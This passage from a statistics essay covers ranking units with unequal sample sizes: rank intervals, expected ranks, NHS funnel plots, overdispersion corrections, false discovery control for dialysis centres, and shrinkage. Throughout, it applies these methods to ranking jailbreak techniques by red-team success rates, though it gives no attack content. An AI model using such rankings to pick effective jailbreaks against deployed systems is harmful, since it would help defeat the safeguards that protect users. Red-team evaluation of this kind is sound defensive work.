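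|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 4 / 10 | 40% | 1 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| X | 300 / 1,000 | 30% | 2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Y | 250 / 1,000 | 25% | 3 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 1–3 |
| Z | 120 / 1,000 | 12% | 4 | 4 | 3–4 | 3–4 |

The simulation draws W's true rate from the beta distribution because a normal distribution could give rates below zero. W comes first in 79% of rounds and last in fewer than 1%, so its rank interval ends at 3.

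The last two columns use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the comparisons. A marginal interval involves three comparisons, and a difference counts as clear if it exceeds 2.39 standard errors. Simultaneous intervals involve six, which raises the threshold to 2.64. X is 5 percentage points ahead of Y, and the standard error is 1.99 points, so the difference is 2.51 standard errors. That counts as clear for someone who had planned to ask only about X, but not for someone reading the whole table.

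W isn't clearly different from any other technique, even Z. Its lead over Z is 28 points, but the standard error is about 15.5. The normal approximation is rough with ten trials, but an exact calculation supports the same conclusion. A technique with a true rate of 12% would succeed at least four times in ten with probability 2.4%, which is above the 0.8% allowed in each direction after correcting for three comparisons. Al Mohamad and colleagues dealt with the same weakness by dropping the smallest hospitals from their data, but a red team would not want to drop a promising new technique. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik, Mogstad and Romano, 2024) develops methods that remain valid in small samples, but for a single sample divided into categories, such as voters choosing between parties. Each jailbreak technique has its own sample, so ranking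 them would require a different method, such as exact tests for each pair.

W also affects the other intervals. Z would certainly be last if W were left out, but with W included it could be third, because ten trials are too few to rule out that W is worse.

### The best order depends on its purpose

An interval takes more effort to read than a single rank. Lingsma, Eijkemans and Steyerberg (2009), in *Incorporating natural variation into IVF clinic league tables*, proposed publishing one number instead, the expected rank. For each unit, the analyst estimates the probability that it is worse than each of the others and adds these up:

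expected rank = 1 + sum of the probabilities of being worse than each other unit

A unit that is certainly the best gets an expected rank of 1. If nothing distinguishes the units, each probability is one half and they all get the middle rank. The paper applied this to 13 Dutch IVF clinics, which had between 180 and 1,513 cycles. The expected ranks ran from 1.4 to 11.9, instead of 1 to 13. Little separated the clinics in fourth and fifth place, which had expected ranks of 5.0 and 5.1.

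These clinics were unusually easy to rank. By the paper's estimate, about 90% of the variation between them reflected true differences, a share called rankability. Rankability was only 55% for the ten Dutch hospitals treating stroke patients in *Comparing and ranking hospitals based on outcome* (Roozenbeek, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2009). Six of the ten had expected ranks close to the middle, and using expected ranks changed the hospitals' order.

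Which estimate is best depends on the loss function, a rule for how heavily to penalise each possible error. *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models* (Lin, Louis and colleagues, 2006) shows that ordering units by expected rank minimises the average squared difference between estimated and true ranks. This loss function counts errors everywhere in the table and penalises one large error more than several small ones.

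Someone who only wants to know which units are in the top fifth has a different loss function, because they don't care whether a unit is 50th or 90th out of 100. The best order for them ranks units by their probability of being in the top fifth. In a large table, this is nearly the same as ranking units by the probability that their true rate exceeds a suitable threshold. Limiting the false discovery rate, the share of false alarms among the units selected, is a related but separate goal.

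The four techniques show how much this can matter. Suppose their true rates come from the distribution used in the last section, with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 10 points. Three ways of ordering them then give approximately these results:

| Order by | W | X | Y | Z | W's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected rank | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 2nd |
| Chance that the true rate is above 20% | 84% | over 99% | over 99% | under 1% | 3rd |
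| Chance that the true rate is above 35% | 18% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 1st |

All three orders come from the same data and model. A red team that wants a dependable technique for routine tests should prefer X and Y to W. A red team worried about an unusually strong attack should look at W first, because it is the only one of the four with a real chance of being that strong.

An expected rank also doesn't show how uncertain the rank is. W's expected rank is 2.0, the same as that of a technique that was certainly second, but W has a 39% chance of being first, a 24% chance of being second and a 34% chance of being third. Lingsma and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It seems a serious drawback for a table with very unequal samples, and an interval beside the expected rank would fix it.

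In many tables, avoiding raw ranks matters more than the choice of loss function. Lin and colleagues simulated 200 units whose sampling variances differed by up to a factor of 100, as they would between 10 and 1,000 trials. Compared with the best possible ranks, raw ranks had 23% more squared error, and ranks based on shrunk rates had less than 1% more. Even the best ranks can be unreliable. The best method placed some American dialysis centres in the tenth with the highest mortality when they had only a 45% chance of truly being in the highest fifth.

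### Do wide intervals tell a decision-maker anything?

The safer methods can give rank intervals so wide that they may seem useless to a patient choosing a clinic or a red team deciding which weakness to fix first. Al Mohamad and colleagues compared 61 Dutch hospitals by deaths within 30 days of surgery for an abdominal aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the main artery. After they adjusted for how ill the patients were, the simultaneous 90% intervals covered practically the whole range of ranks, from 1st to 61st, for every hospital.

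To check whether the method was too weak to find differences, the researchers applied it to the same hospitals and patients, but with the type of surgery as the outcome. This time it ruled out 54 of the 61 hospitals for first place. A separate test found no sign that death rates varied between hospitals by more than chance would produce. The wide intervals therefore meant that a patient had little reason to choose between these hospitals by their death rates.

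The complaint is stronger when the units do differ. In simulations where the standard deviation of the true values was twice the sampling error, the intervals from Tukey's test still spanned an average of 81% of the possible ranks with 10 units and 91% with 50. All the intervals contained the true ranks in more than 99% of trials, although the target was 90%, so they were wider than necessary. The researchers suggest a correction for cases where no two units are exactly equal, but it narrows the intervals only to 73% and 83%.

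Someone who has to choose today should usually take the option with the best expected result, even if its interval is wide. But ranks are a poor guide to how much the choice matters, because they hide the size of the differences. The interval for Bourne Hall's rank covered 22 places, but its success rate was known quite precisely, and the rate matters more to a patient. In a commentary published with the fertility study, Colin Sanderson and Martin McKee suggested ordering such tables by something other than performance, such as geography, and giving ranks for several recent years to show how unstable they were.

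Intervals matter more when acting on a ranking is expensive. In an experiment in and around Seattle, researchers helped low-income families move to neighbourhoods whose estimated upward mobility was in the top third for the county. The researchers used the same estimates to predict how much children would benefit. Mogstad and colleagues showed that a neighbourhood's place in the top third might reflect chance. Moving there could still be a reasonable bet, but the predictions were probably too optimistic, since the highest estimates are more likely to have been inflated by chance.

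The intervals help show where more data would be most useful. Wright's *Optimal tightening of the KWW joint confidence region for a ranking* studies how to divide a sample between units to narrow the parts of a ranking that matter most. Among the four techniques, W is the obvious choice for more trials. If it had 40 successes in 100 trials instead of 4 in 10, the simultaneous interval for its rank would shrink from 1–4 to 1–2.

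## English hospital indicators: funnel plots instead of a ranking

Rank intervals show how uncertain a ranking is, but readers still see a ranking. In 2005 David Spiegelhalter, who had helped write both the fertility clinic study and the 1996 critique of league tables, proposed replacing the ranking with a funnel plot. The plot shows each hospital as a point, with its observed rate on the vertical axis and its number of patients on the horizontal axis. A horizontal line marks a target rate. Curved lines above and below it, called control limits, show how far from the target a hospital of each size would usually fall by chance alone. The limits are far apart for small hospitals and close together for large ones, so they form a funnel lying on its side.

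Researchers who combine the results of many medical studies had used similar plots since 1984 to look for signs that some studies were missing, according to *Understanding and interpreting funnel plots for the clinician* (Godavitarne, Robertson and colleagues, 2018). Spiegelhalter's version became the standard way of comparing clinical results in England's National Health Service (NHS), according to the University of Cambridge's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*. In April 2013, for example, an analysis with funnel plots contributed to the decision to restart children's heart surgery at Leeds General Infirmary. In *NHS League Tables* (2025), however, the Socialist Health Association objects to a government plan to introduce league tables across the NHS.

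### Drawing the funnel

The analyst first chooses a target rate t, such as the national average or an official goal. The control limits lie a fixed number of standard errors on either side of it. For a hospital with n patients, they are

t ± 1.96 √( t(1 − t) / n )  and  t ± 3.09 √( t(1 − t) / n )

A hospital exactly on target has about a 5% chance of falling outside the 95% limits (the inner pair) and a 0.2% chance of falling outside the 99.8% limits (the outer pair). Unlike a confidence interval, these limits don't depend on the hospital's results, so the analyst can draw them before the data arrive.

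With small samples, the formula can give impossible limits, as the textbook confidence interval does. For a target of 20% and ten trials, the lower 95% limit would be −4.8%. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) uses exact binomial probabilities instead. It adds half the probability of the observed result to the total probability of all more extreme results. If the sum is below 2.5%, the point is outside the 95% limits.

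For a jailbreak technique with a true success rate of 20%, the chance of more than five successes in ten trials is 0.64%, and the chance of exactly five is 2.64%. Five successes therefore give 0.64 + 1.32 = 1.96%, which is just outside. Four successes give 7.7%, which is inside. Interpolating between these results puts the limit at 4.79 successes, or 47.9%. No successes at all give half of 10.7%, or 5.4%, so even complete failure is inside, and the lower limit is simply zero. The same method gives these limits for other sample sizes:

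| Trials | 95% limits | 99.8% limits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 to 47.9% | 0 to 64.8% |
| 100 | 12.5 to 28.1% | 8.6 to 33.2% |
| 10,000 | 19.2 to 20.8% | 18.8 to 21.2% |

The calculation treats the target as exactly known, which can be unfair if the target comes from a small sample. From 2004 the government required English hospital trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals, to reduce infections with MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium. Each trust's targets depended on its count for 2003–04. Taunton and Somerset had only 23 cases that year, after 37 the year before. It had 40, 41 and 38 cases in the next three years. Spiegelhalter and colleagues point out that it missed targets based on one unusually good year.

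Red teams have no national average to use as a target. Dividing all successes by all trials gives a figure that mostly reflects the technique with the most trials. Suppose one technique has a 10% success rate over 100,000 trials, and nineteen others each have 3 successes in 10. The pooled rate is 10.04%, although nineteen of the twenty techniques had an observed rate of 30%. Weighting each technique equally gives 29%, but that average is much noisier. A red team needs to state which target it chose, because the target determines which techniques look unusual.

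### What a point inside the funnel means

A funnel plot handles the earlier exercise with twenty equally good techniques much better than a ranking does. With a 20% target, all twenty stay inside the 99.8% limits in about 97% of repetitions. The twenty-first technique, which was better than the others, almost always falls outside them.

However, a point inside the funnel shows only that the result is compatible with the target, and almost any result from ten trials is. A technique that never works needs 14 trials to fall below the lower 95% limit and 28 to fall below the lower 99.8% limit. A technique that works half the time needs seven successes in ten trials to rise above the upper 99.8% limit, and it has only a 17% chance of getting them.

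Very large samples have the opposite problem. A technique with a true rate of 22% and 10,000 trials lands outside the 99.8% limits about 97% of the time, although few people would care about a two-percentage-point difference. A reader who assumed that the points outside the funnel were the strong techniques could easily pick this one and overlook the one that works half the time. Giving points with fewer than 28 trials a different colour would help readers avoid mistaking "too few trials to tell" for "average".

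Some official uses of the plots do not make this distinction. In England, a result outside the 95% limits counts as an "alert" and one outside the 99.8% limits as an "alarm", according to *Addressing Missing Data in Patient‐Reported Outcome Measures (PROMS)*. One NHS payment scheme makes hospitals ineligible for bonuses if their results are below the lower 99.8% limit. A hospital with very few patients is very unlikely to fall below that limit, even if its care is poor.

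A point outside the funnel may also be a false alarm. Spiegelhalter and colleagues plotted the change in MRSA rates at 168 trusts between 2006–07 and 2007–08. Sixteen trusts fell outside the 95% limits, but chance alone would have put about eight there. Only three fell outside the 99.8% limits. False alarms increase with the number of units compared, so they are a bigger problem for the thousands of dialysis centres in the United States.

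### When most hospitals fall outside

The MRSA data fitted their funnel fairly well, but some other English indicators did not fit at all. For example, 5.5% of patients nationally returned to hospital as emergencies within 30 days of going home, and most hospitals' rates were outside the 99.8% limits. For a hospital with 50,000 discharges, those limits would run from about 5.2% to 5.8%, so a rate of 6% would count as an alarm. In 2003 the regulator used a similar method to sort hospitals into five bands, which contributed to their public star ratings, and it put far too many hospitals in the top and bottom bands.

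Statisticians call this overdispersion, meaning that the observed rates vary more than sampling chance alone would explain. Spiegelhalter and colleagues list four possible causes. First, very large samples make the limits so narrow that trivial differences fall outside them. Second, an indicator may reflect policy more than chance. The hospital with the highest readmission rate, 8.1%, was a women's hospital that may have deliberately made it easy for patients to return. Third, the adjustment for case mix may be poor. The hospital with the lowest rate, 2.2%, specialised in cancer. Fourth, some hospitals may really give much better care than others.

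The best remedy for overdispersion is to find its cause and adjust for it, but that often fails. For instance, comparing each hospital only with others of the same type hardly reduced the overdispersion in readmissions. Regulators could also drop the indicator, but some indicators are too important to drop. The remaining option is to widen the funnel plot's limits.

Jailbreak rankings will probably have the same problem. For example, the limits for the most common strategies in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena would be extremely narrow.

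### Two ways to widen the funnel

Both corrections start from z-scores. A unit's z-score is its distance from the target, measured in standard errors:

z = (observed rate − target) / standard error at the target

If every unit is on target, the average of the squared z-scores, φ, should be close to 1. The first correction multiplies every standard error by the square root of φ. If φ is 4, the funnel becomes twice as wide everywhere.

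A few extreme hospitals could inflate φ so much that they ended up inside their own widened limits, so the analyst reduces their influence before calculating the average. One way is Winsorising, for example by replacing the lowest tenth of the z-scores with the 10th percentile and the highest tenth with the 90th. The NHS's main hospital mortality indicator discards the extreme values instead, according to CRAN's *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios*, a guide to funnel-plot software. Winsorising makes φ too small because it also pulls in values that were extreme only by chance. With a tenth replaced at each end, the average squared z-score would be about 0.68 even if every hospital were on target. Spiegelhalter and colleagues knew of an adjustment for this but generally left it out because it made the limits rather wide.

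The second correction assumes that the true rates differ, with a between-unit variance of τ², the same quantity that shrinkage uses. The limits become

target ± 3.09 √( s² + τ² )

where s is the standard error at the target. As a sample grows, s shrinks towards zero but τ does not, so the funnel narrows to a band of constant width. For I units, the usual estimate is

τ² = ( Iφ − (I − 1) ) / ( Σw − Σw²/Σw ), with w = 1/s²

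If the top of this fraction is negative, the analyst sets τ² to zero.

Suppose twenty techniques with 1,000 trials each have a φ of 4 around a 20% target. Each s² is 0.00016 and each w is 6,250, so τ² is 61/118,750, or 0.00051, and τ is about 2.3 percentage points. The table below shows the 99.8% limits if the analyst then applies both corrections to techniques with other sample sizes. The limits come from the simple formula, so the first row is rough.

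| Trials | No correction | Multiplied by √φ | With τ² added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 to 59.1% | 0 to 98.2% | 0 to 59.7% |
| 100 | 7.6 to 32.4% | 0 to 44.7% | 5.8 to 34.2% |
| 1,000 | 16.1 to 23.9% | 12.2 to 27.8% | 12.0 to 28.0% |
| 10,000 | 18.8 to 21.2% | 17.5 to 22.5% | 12.9 to 27.1% |

The two corrections give nearly the same limits at 1,000 trials, the sample size used for both estimates, but very different limits at other sizes. If the limits are multiplied, a technique with ten trials would have to succeed every time to stand out. Adding τ² hardly changes the limits for ten trials but makes those for 10,000 trials about six times as wide.

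The choice should therefore depend on why the rates are so spread out. Multiplying by √φ assumes that each unit's sampling error is larger than the formula gives. That would be true if the attempts were not independent, for instance because testers kept rewording the same few requests. When φ is 4, a sample of 1,000 such attempts carries as much information as 250 independent ones. Adding τ² assumes that the formula gives the correct sampling error and that the true rates differ for reasons nobody has measured.

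One set of results is rarely enough to tell which assumption is right. Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally recommend adding τ² because it usually fits hospital data better. The spread of hospitals' results tends to stop narrowing as the hospitals get larger. Results from several periods also help, because a hospital with a high true rate will tend to keep having high results.

The choice can have serious consequences. Spiegelhalter and colleagues plotted deaths after emergency admission at 168 trusts in the third quarter of 2006. Mid Staffordshire, whose poor care was later the subject of a public inquiry, was inside the 99.8% limits when they multiplied by √φ but outside when they added τ².

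### Whether wider limits excuse bad hospitals

Neither correction distinguishes harmless differences from harmful ones. If many hospitals give poor care, φ and τ² both rise, and the limits widen to include them. In the software guide's example, 25 of 54 Arizona hospitals fell outside the uncorrected limits for length of stay, but only nine did after correction. The correction doesn't show that the 16 hospitals now inside the limits were fine.

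*Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’* (Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this concern is justified. The study covers 88 Dutch intensive care units and 759,498 admissions from 2013 to 2023. The Dutch registry draws a new funnel each year and widens its 99.8% limits by the multiplicative method. Only four of the 877 yearly results were above the upper limit.

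The researchers then used the median odds ratio to measure how much the units inside the funnel differed. For two patients with the same predicted risk in two randomly chosen units, it is the higher odds of death divided by the lower, with the median taken over all such pairs. It equals 1 if the units do not differ. It was 1.126 for results inside the narrow 95% limits and 1.205 for all results inside the widened 99.8% limits, both clearly above 1. Some units had high death rates year after year without ever crossing the widened limits.

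Those units did not necessarily give poor care. The risk score leaves out some serious conditions, including chronic lung disease, so their patients may have been sicker than their scores indicated. But the study shows that being inside the funnel is a poor reason to stop investigating a unit, and that combining several years of data can reveal differences that are not visible in yearly plots.

The objection is even stronger for jailbreaks, because a red team runs its tests to find differences between techniques, while a hospital regulator can treat small unexplained differences as a nuisance. In the table above, a technique with a 25% success rate over 10,000 trials is inside the limits with τ² added, even though its true rate is almost certainly above 20% if the trials are independent. The limits with τ² added are useful for judging whether a technique is unusual among techniques, but the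 uncorrected limits are better for judging whether it beats the target.

A funnel plot can show limits calculated with and without an allowance for overdispersion. Reports on the NHS mortality indicator include both, according to *Stafford Hospital* in *Significance*. A red team could do the same, after correcting for any attempts that were not independent.

### What readers do with the plots

Two randomised trials have compared how people act on league tables and on charts with control limits. The larger, *A randomized comparison between league tables and funnel plots* (Anell, Hagberg and colleagues, 2017), randomly assigned 221 administrators and clinicians in Swedish health care to see either league tables or funnel plots. Both formats showed results for four measures of cancer care, with 12 to 16 hospitals for each. For every hospital, participants could suggest doing nothing, asking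 for more information or intervening.

People who saw league tables suggested action 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those who saw funnel plots. The funnel-plot group made more appropriate decisions on average, but it also failed more often to act when it should have.

The earlier trial, *A randomised controlled trial of league tables and control charts* (2004) by Tom Marshall, Mohammed Mohammed and Andrew Rouse, used death rates. Godavitarne and colleagues report that it also found league tables led people to pick out more units for investigation than necessary.

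Funnel plots seem to reduce false alarms but let some problems go undetected. That tradeoff is worthwhile if an investigation is expensive or could ruin a surgeon's reputation. It is less suitable for a red team, because missing a strong technique is usually worse than retesting a weak one.

*The use of Control Charts by Laypeople and Hospital Decision-Makers* (Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev, 2017) found that control limits helped both groups identify unusual results more accurately, but helped them less in deciding where to go for treatment or whether to investigate.

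*The pros and cons of funnel plots* (Rakow, Wright and colleagues, 2015) reports two studies with 172 members of the public. Most participants could read facts from the plots accurately. Accuracy was lower among people who were poor with numbers, and on questions that asked about deaths when the plot showed survival, or the reverse. When choosing a hospital, participants sensibly considered both its results and its number of patients, but the lines on the plot also led them to distinguish between hospitals with similar rates. Two techniques on either side of a control limit may differ by a single success, so a red team that publishes a funnel plot should print the counts as well.

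## American dialysis centres: naming the worst without too many false alarms

A funnel plot compares each unit with a single target, but people who read a ranking also compare the units with each other. A table of k units contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so 27 jailbreak techniques give 351 pairs. If all 27 had the same true success rate and someone tested every pair at the 5% level, about 18 pairs would still look different.

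Regulators face a similar problem when they name the worst health care providers. American dialysis centres, which clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, receive one to five stars, and 4% get only one. Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Invidious Comparisons*, estimated that even with the best method of picking the worst 4%, half of the centres picked would not belong in that group.

### Two ways to count false findings

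A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real difference. Testing at the 5% level means declaring a finding whenever the p-value is below 0.05. If nothing differs, one test gives a false finding 5% of the time, but eight independent tests give at least one 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸), and twenty give at least one 64% of the time. This probability of at least one false finding is called the family-wise error rate.

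The Bonferroni correction, also used for the simultaneous rank intervals, keeps this rate at or below 5%. With 351 comparisons, a p-value has to be below 0.05/351, or 0.00014, so a difference must exceed 3.8 standard errors instead of 1.96. Many real differences go undetected as a result.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among the findings declared. If it is 5%, a list of 100 findings will contain about five false ones. *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials* points out that this rate equals the familywise error rate when nothing differs, because every finding is then false. When many units differ, limiting the false discovery rate is less strict than limiting the familywise error rate, because it allows a few errors among many correct findings.

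### The Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg procedures

Suppose a red team tests whether each of eight techniques has a true success rate different from 20%. The table lists the techniques from the smallest p-value to the largest, with each procedure's threshold at each position.

| Technique | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.05/8 = 0.0063 | 0.05 × 1/8 = 0.0063 |
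| B | 0.006 | 0.05/7 = 0.0071 | 0.05 × 2/8 = 0.0125 |
| C | 0.008 | 0.05/6 = 0.0083 | 0.05 × 3/8 = 0.0188 |
| D | 0.026 | 0.05/5 = 0.0100 | 0.05 × 4/8 = 0.0250 |
| E | 0.030 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | 0.05 × 5/8 = 0.0313 |
| F | 0.045 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | 0.05 × 6/8 = 0.0375 |
| G | 0.200 | 0.05/2 = 0.0250 | 0.05 × 7/8 = 0.0438 |
| H | 0.600 | 0.05/1 = 0.0500 | 0.05 × 8/8 = 0.0500 |

Without a correction, the team would declare six findings, A to F. Bonferroni uses 0.05/8 for every technique, which leaves only A and B.

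Holm's procedure starts at the top of the list and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. A, B and C pass and D fails, so the team declares only the first three as findings. The procedure limits the family-wise error rate to 5%, just as Bonferroni does. To see why, suppose that m of the techniques have a true rate of 20%. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least m techniques remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/m. The chance that any of the m p-values falls below 0.05/m is at most 5%.

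The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead. It works up from the bottom and stops at the first p-value at or below its threshold. H, G and F fail, but E passes, so the team declares five findings, E and the four above it. D is included even though its p-value is slightly above its own threshold.

The reason is that a cut-off of t produces at most 8t false findings on average. A cut-off of 0.030 therefore allows at most 0.24 false findings among five, or 4.8%. Adding F would raise this to 0.36 among six, or 6%. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that the procedure works for independent tests, and later work extended it to some kinds of dependence. Pairs in a ranking aren't independent, since one lucky technique will look better than many others at once.

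In 2008 Jones, Ohlssen and Spiegelhalter showed how to control the false discovery rate when testing many health-care providers against a common average. A later study, *Identifying unusual performance in Australian and New Zealand intensive care units*, found 15 units with unusual death rates before correcting for multiple testing, nine high and six low. Limiting the false discovery rate to 5% left seven, all high. Bonferroni limits were stricter still. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* warns that Bonferroni may be too conservative for audits of several hundred surgeons, and suggests controlling the false discovery rate instead.

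Even after a correction, a trivial difference from the average can make a large hospital stand out, as it can on a funnel plot. A regulator who wants to identify the worst hospitals therefore needs to test for something other than a difference from the average.

### Selecting the worst 4%

Gu and Koenker used data on 3,230 dialysis centres that had consistently reported deaths between 2004 and 2018. For each centre, they compared the number of deaths with the number expected from its patients' characteristics. If a centre expects μ deaths and its true death rate is ρ times the expected rate, then

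√( observed deaths / expected deaths )

is roughly normal, with mean √ρ and variance 1/(4μ). Expected deaths thus play the part of sample size. The standard error is 0.16 for a centre that expects 10 deaths and 0.05 for one that expects 90.

They then estimated the distribution of true rates across centres. Most hierarchical models assume this distribution is normal, but Gu and Koenker estimated its shape from the data. They then calculated each centre's tail probability, the probability that its true death rate is among the worst 4%. The cut-off can also be an absolute rate. *Improving the statistical approach to health care provider profiling* (Christiansen and Morris, 1997) considers the probability that a hospital's true death rate after heart surgery exceeded 3.33%.

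The method ranks the centres by tail probability and names them in order until it reaches one of two limits. The capacity limit is the largest share of centres the regulator is willing to name, such as 4%. The other limit is on the false discovery rate, which is easy to estimate because a centre with a tail probability of 80% has a 20% chance of being a false discovery. If the first five tail probabilities are 95%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 30%, the expected share of false discoveries is 19% for the first four centres and 29% for all five, so a regulator with a 20% limit would name only the first four.

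A false discovery here is a centre that isn't truly among the worst 4%, even if it is worse than average. The table gives the estimated false discovery rates for 2004–2006 when only the capacity limit applied:

| Centres ranked by | Worst 4% | Worst 20% | Best 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed / expected deaths | 54.5% | 40.6% | 60.0% |
| p-value | 53.2% | 39.9% | 62.0% |
| Shrunk rate (posterior mean) | 51.7% | 39.8% | 59.2% |
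| Tail probability | 51.7% | 39.7% | 58.9% |

A regulator trying to name the worst 4% of centres would pick 129. About 70 of those would be false discoveries if it used raw rates, and about 67 if it used tail probabilities. The better method barely helps because the data contain too little information.

Gu and Koenker show that this is a general problem. If the true values follow a normal distribution and the measurement error has the same variance, slightly more than half of the units selected for the top tenth don't belong there, even if the analyst knows the distribution exactly. When the true variance is five times the error variance, the share of wrong selections falls to 30%. Many of these mistakes are near misses. Half of the wrongly selected units are within about 0.5 standard deviations of the cut-off in the first case and about 0.25 in the second.

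A false discovery limit makes a list more reliable but much shorter. The five-star rating goes to 22% of centres, which would be 711 of those in the study. Selecting them by raw rates gives an estimated false discovery rate of 43%, so about 405 would deserve five stars. Using tail probabilities and a 20% limit selects 230 centres, of which about 184 would deserve them. This removes most of the false discoveries, but also loses more than half of the excellent centres on the raw-rate list.

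The ratings were also unstable. When Gu and Koenker graded the centres by tail probability in successive three-year periods, only 33% of those in the worst group stayed there in the next period, and 35% moved up to the middle group.

### Which methods favour small samples

The four methods have similar error rates for dialysis centres, but they can disagree completely when sample sizes are very unequal. For example, we can compare techniques W and X from the earlier example with a technique V that had 2,500 successes in 10,000 trials. As before, the true rates have a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The p-value measures the evidence that a technique's true rate is above 20%, so it gives the same order as the number of standard errors above 20%.

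| | W | X | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes / trials | 4 / 10 | 300 / 1,000 | 2,500 / 10,000 |
| Raw rate | **40%** | 30% | 25% |
| Standard errors above 20% | 1.6 | 7.9 | **12.5** |
| Shrunk rate | 27.7% | **29.8%** | 25.0% |
| Chance that the true rate is above 35% | **18%** | under 1% | under 1% |

Ranking by p-value exactly reverses the raw order. V comes first because its large sample gives very strong evidence that it is slightly better than average, but the same sample also shows that V isn't one of the strongest techniques.

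Gu and Koenker tried to pick out the least effective 1% of teachers in a simulation modelled on pupils' test scores in Los Angeles. The false discovery rate was 63% with p-values, compared with 30% for raw estimates and 28% for ordinary shrinkage.

Small samples are more likely to rank highly by tail probability than by shrunk rate. When Gu and Koenker selected the best dialysis centres by tail probability, they got a few more small centres than with ordinary shrinkage, but fewer than with raw rates. This makes tail probability the best of the four for finding unusually strong jailbreaks, although W's 18% depends heavily on the assumed distribution.

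### Does shrinkage make corrections unnecessary?

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) argue in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* that a good hierarchical model can replace these corrections in most social research. Their first argument is that the corrections guard against an unlikely mistake, claiming a difference where none exists. No two American states have exactly the same average test score, for example, but a researcher can still be wrong about which state is better, or by how much. Gelman and his colleagues want to avoid those errors instead.

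Their second argument is that shrinkage already prevents many false findings. Bonferroni leaves the estimates alone and widens their intervals, whereas shrinkage moves the estimates closer together. If two units have the same sampling variance s², and τ² is the variance of the true rates, the difference between them in standard errors becomes

difference after shrinkage = raw difference × √( τ² / (τ² + s²) )

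With shrinkage and the same distribution of true rates as before, two techniques with ten trials each must have raw rates at least 3.16 standard errors apart to count as clearly different. With 1,000 trials each, the threshold is 1.98. A Bonferroni correction for 351 pairs would set it at 3.8 in both cases. Shrinkage therefore corrects heavily when the data are noisy and hardly at all when they are precise, however many pairs there are.

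Gelman and colleagues tested this with simulations based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools, which gives 28 pairs of schools to compare. When the true effects varied little compared with the noise, the usual tests found at least one significant difference in 47% of simulations, and 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. The hierarchical model found at least one in 5% of simulations, and 89% had the right sign. When the true effects varied twice as much, the share with the right sign was 86% for the usual tests and 96% for the model.

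The argument is weaker where many effects could be exactly zero. Gelman and colleagues accept that this happens in genetics, and it may happen with jailbreaks if a new defence blocks a whole family of techniques. A simple hierarchical model also treats all units as interchangeable before any results are in. Gelman and colleagues warn against modelling 120 combinations of sex, race, treatment and outcome this way, and a mixture of automated and handmade jailbreaks raises the same problem.

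In *The Identification of “Unusual” Health-Care Providers From a Hierarchical Model*, Jones and Spiegelhalter (2011) accept that an analyst who only describes each provider's rate might ignore multiple testing. But an analyst who names particular providers as unusual has to consider, at least informally, how often the method names the wrong ones.

Jones and Spiegelhalter also show that a hierarchical model can give almost no protection against false alarms if the analyst only asks whether a provider's true rate is above average. Some researchers had called a provider unusual if this was very probably so. Jones and Spiegelhalter tried this rule on *Clostridium difficile* infections at 163 English hospital trusts, whose rates differed widely. It flagged almost the same trusts as a test that made no allowance for those differences. With enough data, the rule could flag half of all trusts, because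 half may be above average.

In the dialysis study, shrinkage improved the lists slightly, but more than half of the centres on the shrunk list of the worst 4% were still false discoveries. A regulator can't use shrinkage alone to decide where to end the list. However, the same hierarchical model provides the tail probabilities, which can be used to estimate the false discovery rate without a separate Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Gelman and colleagues therefore seem right that a good model can replace a correction, as long as the analyst uses it to check the list as well as to estimate the centres' rates.

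This requires a good model. In the simulation with teachers, Gu and Koenker set a false discovery limit of 10%. When they assumed a normal distribution, the actual rate was 3% for the worst 1% of teachers and 15% for the worst 10%. With the more flexible distribution, it was 8% and 10%. Twenty-seven techniques are far too few to estimate the distribution's shape as well as they could with 10,000 teachers.

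### Why the winner's rate is too high

Even if the top-ranked technique really is the best, its observed rate is probably too high. Each technique's observed rate is correct on average, but a technique is more likely to rank first when chance has raised its rate.

In the earlier exercise with twenty equally good techniques, ten of which had only ten trials, the winner's observed rate averages about 41%, although its true rate is 20%. If all twenty had 1,000 trials, the winner's observed rate would average about 22%. The bias also shrinks if one technique is far better than the others, because it would have won without luck.

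Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow for this. Suppose 27 techniques have equal true rates and equally large samples. Each technique's 95% interval has a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above the true rate. If any of the intervals does, the winner's does, so the winner's interval contains its true rate only about 50% of the time (0.975²⁷).

Gu and Koenker note that Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, among others, have developed confidence intervals for top-ranked units. One way to build such an interval is to account for the fact that the winner's rate had to be higher than the runner-up's. Shrinkage also removes the bias if the model is right. A simpler option for a red team is to run new trials of the winner and report the success rate from those alone.

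### False alarms and missed attacks

For someone deciding which jailbreaks to defend against, a missed technique usually matters more than a false alarm. The family-wise error rate is therefore a poor guide, because it measures the chance of even one false alarm, however many strong techniques the list contains. It suits a public claim that one technique beats all the others, because a single mistake makes that claim false.

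Gu and Koenker's framework shows how to weigh the two errors. If a false alarm costs λ times as much as a miss, and there is no limit on the length of the list, the best rule is to select every unit whose tail probability is at least

λ / (1 + λ)

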